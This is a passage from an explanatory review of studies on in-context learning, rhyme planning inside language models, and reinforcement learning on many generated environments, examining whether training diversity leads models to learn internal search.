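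The type of network also mattered, as it did for DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same data, using 60 combinations of design and training settings, and none performed better than chance at in-context learning.

This is good evidence that more classes discourage memorizing, but the task is the same for every class. The network has to find a matching character and copy its label, which an induction head could do without any search. The experiment therefore varied the amount to memorize far more than the number of procedures to learn.

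### Removing patterns from real text

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of phrases in web text that follow a similar template in the same passage, such as "founded in 1912" and, some sentences later, "rebuilt in 1950". The first phrase acts as an example for the second, much like an example in a prompt.

To find such pairs, they trained a model for one small step on the earlier phrase and measured how much this helped it predict the last token of the later one:

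strength = log p(token after the step) − log p(token before the step).

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the strength is about 0.18. This gives a rough definition of tasks in text, by which two phrases belong to the same task if training on one helps a model predict the other. The pairs ranged from exact repetitions to basketball players followed by their positions. The phrases were 343 tokens apart on average, so attending to more than neighbouring words helps a model predict text.

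Chen and colleagues then continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on damaged text. In one version, they replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token. In a control version, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

Damaging the parallel phrases reduced in-context accuracy (measured as points above guessing) by 51.1% on average, while random damage reduced it by 1.5%. Accuracy fell by 52% in the model with 345 million parameters, from 34.8 points to 16.7, and by 38% in the largest model, with 1.6 billion, from 38.7 to 24.0. When Chen and colleagues trained the damaged models directly on each task, they did about as well as the control models, so the damage had mainly affected their ability to learn a task from examples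 in the prompt.

When the experimenters damaged only the pairs that were not exact repetitions, in-context accuracy still fell by 37.9%. Accuracy at copying fell by 81.8%, even though the repetitions that would seem to teach copying were intact. Practice on one kind of pattern apparently supports a skill that models use on other kinds.

Chen and colleagues conclude that diverse parallel structures are crucial for in-context learning. They show that the structures matter, but didn't compare text with many kinds of structure to text with few. They also started from models that could already learn in context, and chose noise that would make the models unlearn this ability. A model trained from scratch on text without the structures might have found other ways to learn it.

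### Mixtures of function families

Training on varied data can also produce an ability that doesn't extend beyond the kinds of data seen in training. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on sequences of inputs x and outputs f(x), with a new function f for each sequence. In one experiment, half the functions were weighted sums of 20 variables and the other half used only two of them.

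After 16 examples, too few to determine 20 weights exactly, the network trained on this mixture predicted each family about as well as a network trained on that family alone. The networks trained on a single family did badly on each other's functions. The mixed network had evidently learned to recognize the family from the examples and use the right method. In some comparisons, larger networks were better at this.

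Other networks were trained on a mixture of straight lines and cosine waves. They fitted either kind well, but when the examples came from the sum of a line and a wave, their predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated. They also failed on waves with frequencies far from those in training. The average training frequency was 1, and only about 100 of roughly a billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

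The network's failure on the combined functions is evidence that it was not searching for the best-fitting sum of a line and a wave, since that search would have handled them. It may still have been doing a narrower search, among lines and among waves separately, which would have failed in the same way. The supply of training functions was unlimited, but they came from only two families.

The limit now seems less absolute, because the networks in a later paper, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, handled some linear tasks from outside their training region. What the limit means for text is less clear because, as Yadlowsky and colleagues note, nobody has clearly defined a task family in text or a combination of two. They also tried to train a transformer on the same functions with the numbers converted to tokens, but its loss barely fell.

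### Rhyme words selected in advance

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes internally before it reaches the end of the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to break down the model's internal activity into features, each of which is active for something recognizable. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line.

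When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end on "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for an unrelated final word into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for a planned ending in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

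Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the difference between a model's average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with, for example, "sick" and at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", then added 1.5 times that difference to the model's activity as it processed a new line. The second line then had the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly, except in a few models that already rhymed poorly.

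The words before the rhyme changed as well. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line already led toward it. When the model answered questions, a similar intervention changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among the models they tested.

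But the last word of the first line was the only position where the rhyme intervention worked in every model. Intervening there may have changed the sound that the model later uses to find a rhyme, rather than a plan for the coming word. Ma and Rui tested this in models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, by replacing a model's activity at the line break with its activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, but replacing the activity there had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B. That model then used the other poem's rhyme in up to 63% of its outputs, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems and has an error range of 48% to 78%. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect. The other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, took the rhyme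 directly from the last word of the first line.

Other studies also contradict the universal claim. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B improvised the poem that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. On programming problems, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as a plan only if it causes a specific later word or concept and shapes the text leading up to that word or concept. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the ability to plan grew with size. Models that planned had features for a coming word such as "accountant", which caused them to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

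*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looks for Anthropic's result in smaller open models and finds no rhyme plan at the line break. Interventions there strongly changed the next token, but their effect disappeared before the end of the line. The models may have chosen each rhyme only when they reached it, or their plans may have taken a form that the tools couldn't detect. Size could also explain the difference, since the paper puts Anthropic's model at 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models it tested.

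A more recent large model provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion as the 2025 study. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a method in which one network describes a model's internal activity in words and another reconstructs the activity from the description. For a simple couplet, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity named "rabbit" as the planned rhyme in advance. Such a description suggests what the activity represents, but without an intervention, it doesn't establish that the activity determines the rhyme.

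### From planned words to optimization

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. Preparing one word that far ahead is a much smaller achievement than pursuing an objective across many situations. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) count considering several possible continuations as part of planning, and the features for "rabbit" and "habit" partly fit that description. An optimizer would also have to score the candidates against an objective.

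Simple association could produce the same two candidates, since the sound of "grab it" might activate both words and the mention of a carrot might strengthen "rabbit". Stronger evidence of search would be a candidate that weakens because no sensible line leads to it, as routes in the Sokoban network weaken when they run into walls. Anthropic's interventions showed that the planned word shapes the line, but not that difficulty completing the line affects the choice of word.

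Because a model takes constant time per token, its search within one token also can't grow with the difficulty of the problem. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system with this limit can't be doing principled reasoning. But comparing two rhymes takes very little computation, and a model that writes out its steps can spread a longer search over many tokens.

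Variety would favour search most if many tasks could use the same planning mechanism. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried between 59% and 93% of the effect of a changed rhyme in four examples. The heads that carried rhyme information contributed little when the model answered questions, a task that relied on a circuit with a similar structure but different components. These two small planning circuits are more like specialized modules than one general optimizer.

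Language models reuse some internal machinery across tasks. In 2026, Anthropic described a small set of internal patterns, the J-space, that Claude can use flexibly. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares the J-space to the small part of human mental activity that people can put into words. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls higher-order cognitive functions. Holding a concept for many uses could support planning, but it is a form of memory and doesn't by itself involve comparing options.

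A simple heuristic can be shared just as widely across very different documents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 2025 study found a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where it helped to predict a journal's year from its volume number.

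### Separating diversity from scale

Developers tend to increase model size, the amount of training text and its variety together, so better in-context learning or planning in a newer model is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them. Comparisons within a family of models help a little. If the Qwen-3 models trained on much the same text, Hanna and Ameisen's results show an effect of size, not variety. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma-3-27B used a plan at the line break and a Llama model more than twice as large did not. Those two models differ in both design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

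Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in models with instruction tuning, which trains a pretrained model to follow requests. Nainani and Watts found that this tuning refined planning behaviour already present in the base model. Pretraining alone can therefore produce some planning, though the variety of the text may not be the reason.

Few studies change only the diversity of the training data. Chan and colleagues came close by varying the number of character classes while keeping the network and the burstiness fixed. Singh and colleagues also kept the total number of images fixed. For text, Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that merging datasets from different domains improved in-context learning. Merging also makes the dataset larger, unless researchers cut it back to the original size. All three studies measured in-context learning, and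 none tested for planning or search.

The method for finding parallel phrases could allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could sort the pairs of phrases by kind, such as repeated names, dates or sentence patterns, and build text collections that differ in the number of kinds but have the same number of tokens, pairs and couplets. They could then train identical models from scratch, one on each collection, and repeat the line-break test. If planning appeared only in the models trained on many kinds of pattern, neither model size nor the amount of text could explain it.

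## Training language models across many interactive environments

Interactive environments are easier to count and vary than patterns in web text, because people build environments one at a time. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models by reinforcement learning on growing collections of generated environments, and some have deliberately varied the size of the collection.

### A generator, rules and a checker

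*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) builds each environment from a template containing the rules, a program that generates problems, and a program that checks answers. The sorting environment, for example, generates a random list of numbers, prompts the model to sort it, and compares the answer with a sorting program's output. A difficulty setting controls the length of the list. The model can't run code, so it has to work out the answer itself.

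The checker can verify an answer without being able to solve the problem. To make a Sudoku, the generator blanks out squares in a complete grid, and the checker only confirms that the model's answer breaks no rule. Environments can therefore train models on problems that no known program solves quickly.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) use the word "environment" more narrowly in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguishing between adding tasks under fixed rules and adding environments with different rules. To count as new, an environment must change the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes or the feedback it gets, in a way the agent can detect by interacting. By this standard, the environments in *RLVE* are arguably many tasks within one environment, since the model always reads a problem, writes an answer and gets a score.

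The number of generated tasks can also be a poor guide to their breadth. DiscoGen, which Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, generates tasks in which an AI agent has to improve parts of a machine-learning method. If a subject area has m parts, d datasets and b versions of the code, the number of possible tasks is

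6b(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

Combining five parts, five datasets and one version gives 33,480 tasks, and adding a sixth dataset raises the number to 111,972. Goldie and colleagues found that prompts tuned on more of these tasks worked better, even in subject areas left out of the tuning. But the tuning changed only the prompts, so this result is not evidence of what training does to a network's parameters.

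### From one environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand, based on sources such as programming contests, logic puzzles and mathematics. They randomly held out 50 for testing and trained models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, with each set containing all the smaller ones. The smallest set had only multiplication, the set of 4 added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network.

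The experiments used four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Base has 7 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. The other three have 1.5 billion parameters each. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had learned to reason in writing by imitation, and DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B-v2 had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

The test used 50 problems from each held-out environment, or 2,500 in all. All four models became more accurate on these problems as the training set grew from 1 environment to 256. Zeng and colleagues present the results as curves and don't list the gain for each training set.

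Every run used the same training settings, so more environments meant less practice on each. A run used 51,200 problems, with 128 in each of 400 steps. These would all be multiplications with one environment, while each of 256 environments would supply about 200 on average. Training must have improved something that many environments share, since the models also did better on environments they had never practised. In the extended version of the 2019 model, such sharing can favour heuristics as well as search.

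Zeng and colleagues conclude that more problems from the same environments can't substitute for new environments. They reason that a single environment can already generate unlimited problems, but they did not test the conclusion by giving the one-environment models much more training.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the improvement to the number of environments alone. Zeng and colleagues trained on only one sequence of sets, so the choice of environments could matter as much as their number. For example, a model trained only on Sudoku might have done better than one trained only on multiplication. Larger sets also contained environments more similar to the held-out ones. The held-out environments include the number puzzle CountdownClose and a sorting problem with two stacks, while the set of 256 includes CountdownEqual and sorting with one stack.

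### Keeping the problems at the right level

The training method compares 16 attempts at each problem and learns from the differences in their scores. If all 16 get the same score, the problem teaches the model nothing. When answers are simply right or wrong and the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶.

This is almost 1 for a problem the model solves half the time, but only about 0.15 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. *RLVE* therefore starts each environment at its easiest level and adds a harder level once the model solves at least 90% of the current hardest problems.

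By step 400, the highest difficulty the models had reached ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment. Zeng and colleagues also trained the models on the same 256 environments with difficulty drawn at random from 0 to 20 throughout. These models did consistently worse, even though the range included every level the adaptive runs had reached. Environment diversity evidently helps more when the problems suit the model's current ability, as it did for the agents in XLand.

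In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 environments. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 hours of computation on H100 chips. Continuing its original training on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. But the model was already improving little on that set, and the new training also adjusted the difficulty of its problems. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole method and does not isolate the effect of environment diversity.

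### Four kinds of programming practice

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, kept the number of problems fixed while changing the number of environments. They trained Qwen3-8B Base either on 20,000 problems from one environment or on 5,000 from each of four:

- Induction: write a program that produces given outputs from given inputs.
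- Deduction: predict what a program will output.
- Abduction: find an input that makes a program produce a given output.
- Fuzzing: find a valid input that makes a program fail a test.

The single-environment model was trained only on induction, the environment closest to ordinary programming problems, and was slightly more likely to solve such problems on its first attempt. The model trained on all four environments was more likely to solve them at least once in ten attempts. It also did better on mathematics, which neither model was trained on in this experiment.

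The choice of environments might explain these differences, but the total number of problems can't. Deduction requires a model to follow a calculation step by step, which could help with mathematics even without the other three environments. Sancaktar and colleagues point out that different environments may train different skills. Training a model on 20,000 deduction problems would show whether that environment alone accounts for the gain.

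They also compared training on 25,000 and 81,000 real programming problems. Performance levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set did not improve it proportionally. This is more direct evidence that adding similar problems has limited value, although the problems came from existing collections and their difficulty did not adjust to the model.

### Transfer between a few environments

In the studies by Zeng's and Sancaktar's groups, models mostly solve self-contained problems. Agents that shop online or move around a simulated house must also handle different actions and feedback. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five such environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a simulated household (ALFWorld), a grid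 world (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft).

Training raised scores in the training environment by 15 to 79 points. In the other environments, the average gain was 3.32 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.44 for one with 7 billion. Individual results varied widely. Training the larger model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, probably because both environments reward well-chosen search terms. Training it on BabyAI lowered its WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list.

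Adding a second training environment didn't reliably improve transfer. After training on TextCraft alone, the larger model scored 38.30 on WebShop, but further training on BabyAI lowered this to 23.0. Xi and colleagues also trained models on all five environments together. These models did well overall, but no environment was held out, so the study can't show whether training on five improves transfer to a sixth.

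Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment lowered success in others more often than it raised it. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory), or a version of Sokoban with one box. The model had first learned from sample runs in three of the environments, so that it had some success in all four. Training on any one environment then lowered its success rate in each of the other three.

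The two studies found opposite effects of ALFWorld training on WebShop scores. The score of Xi and colleagues' larger model rose from 28.59 to 34.31, while that of Liu and colleagues' model fell from 38.3 to 30.5. The studies used different models and preparation, so transfer depends on more than which two environments are involved.

### Long plans and detailed observations

Liu and colleagues looked for features of the training environments that might explain how much performance the model lost in other environments. They measured the average length of the text describing each state and the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. The last column of the table shows the average change in success rate across the other three environments.

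| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change in the training environment (points) | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The model lost the least performance after training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which combine long attempts with detailed descriptions. WebShop has detailed descriptions but shorter attempts, while ALFWorld has longer attempts but less detailed descriptions. This pattern would fit the idea that environments requiring longer plans teach more general skills.

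However, this evidence comes from only four environments, and Liu and colleagues call it "indicative rather than conclusive". Attempts in ALFWorld are also only 1.5 steps shorter on average than in SciWorld. Failed attempts count as 50 steps, so the average partly reflects how often the model fails, which may have little to do with planning.

The amount learned in the training environment could also matter. With longer training on SciWorld, the model's gain there rose to 41.8 points, but its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.0. With longer training on Sokoban, the gain rose to 68.4 points and the loss to 4.7. That loss was still smaller than the loss from training on ALFWorld, so the amount learned doesn't explain all the differences.

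Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of detailed descriptions directly by adding irrelevant text to the training observations, such as a shopping page shown on a monitor in the simulated house. The added text raised the model's combined success rate in the other environments in all six comparisons, although success fell in some individual environments. The text did not change the tasks or their solutions, so the benefit can't have come from a greater need to plan. The model may have learned to pick out relevant information. Liu and colleagues did not separately vary how much planning an environment required.

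### Learning a new game over several attempts

Training can also teach a model to gather information on one attempt and use it on the next, as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack. Each model played three episodes of each game instance, with the earlier episodes still in its input, and its reward was the number of successes. The researchers then tested the models on mazes and Mastermind, which were not used in training.

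They describe the aim as low regret, the gap between the best possible total and the agent's expected total:

regret = T × J* − E[G₁ + … + G_T].

Here T is the number of episodes, J* is the best average result per episode, and G is the result of each episode. Suppose the best possible player succeeds 90% of the time, while the agent's chances of success over three episodes are 30%, 60% and 90%. Its regret is then 2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9 successes. A failed first episode can be worthwhile if it provides information that makes success more likely in the next two.

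Lin and colleagues report that a trained model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the new games, and did much better than models trained by standard reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that training over several episodes can teach in-context learning that transfers. They report no comparison between sets of games of different sizes, so the result doesn't show whether the number of games matters. The new games may also be more familiar than they seem, since Mastermind, like Wordle, requires a player to find a hidden sequence from feedback on earlier guesses.

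### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a broader test of performance on unfamiliar interactive tasks. Its games have no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, but the best score for a leading AI model at release was 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

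Models became much better at these games in six months, but it isn't clear whether training on more varied environments was responsible. Developers don't disclose the full training mixes of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how many environments a model was trained on or how closely they resembled the test games.

The harness also affects the score. On the same day, the foundation reported 99.9% for the same model on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Training environments can't explain the 37-point difference, because the model was the same.

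### Search in written reasoning

A language model that reasons in writing can work on a Sudoku by trying a number, following the consequences, and trying another if it finds a contradiction. The models with 1.5 billion parameters in *RLVE* could write up to 24,576 tokens per problem during training, which is enough for many such attempts.

The model computes each token in one forward pass through the network's layers. Even if its text compares many options, each pass might use only heuristics, such as "after a contradiction, go back to the last guess". The search would then take place across many passes, linked by the text, rather than within any single pass. A model can therefore get better at new environments by writing out better searches, without searching more inside the network. Whether this counts as learned optimization depends on whether one treats the text as part of the system.

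Liu and colleagues trained and tested models with and without written reasoning. Their ALFWorld-trained model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with written reasoning but only 1.0% without it. Its gain on ALFWorld itself shrank much less, from 60.6 points to 51.3. The same starting model improved more on Sokoban when trained without written reasoning (60.7 points, compared with 35.7), but it did worse in all three other environments. A different starting model learned Sokoban better with written reasoning.

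The model can therefore learn to solve simple Sokoban levels without writing out a plan, though it may use either heuristics or internal planning. The poorer transfer after training without written reasoning may mean that this training taught less general skills, or that the model needed to write to cope with unfamiliar environments. Testing each trained model with and without written reasoning would help separate these explanations.

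Training in a single environment can also make a model write less. After Xi and colleagues trained their smaller model on easy BabyAI tasks, its average number of turns per task fell from 10.76 to 4.19, and the text it wrote fell from 625 tokens per task to 161, or from about 58 tokens per turn to 38. The model became more efficient, perhaps because it had learned habits that made some of its reasoning unnecessary. If such habits don't work across more varied environments, training on those environments may encourage models to keep reasoning in writing. That would be different from the internal search that the 2019 argument predicts.
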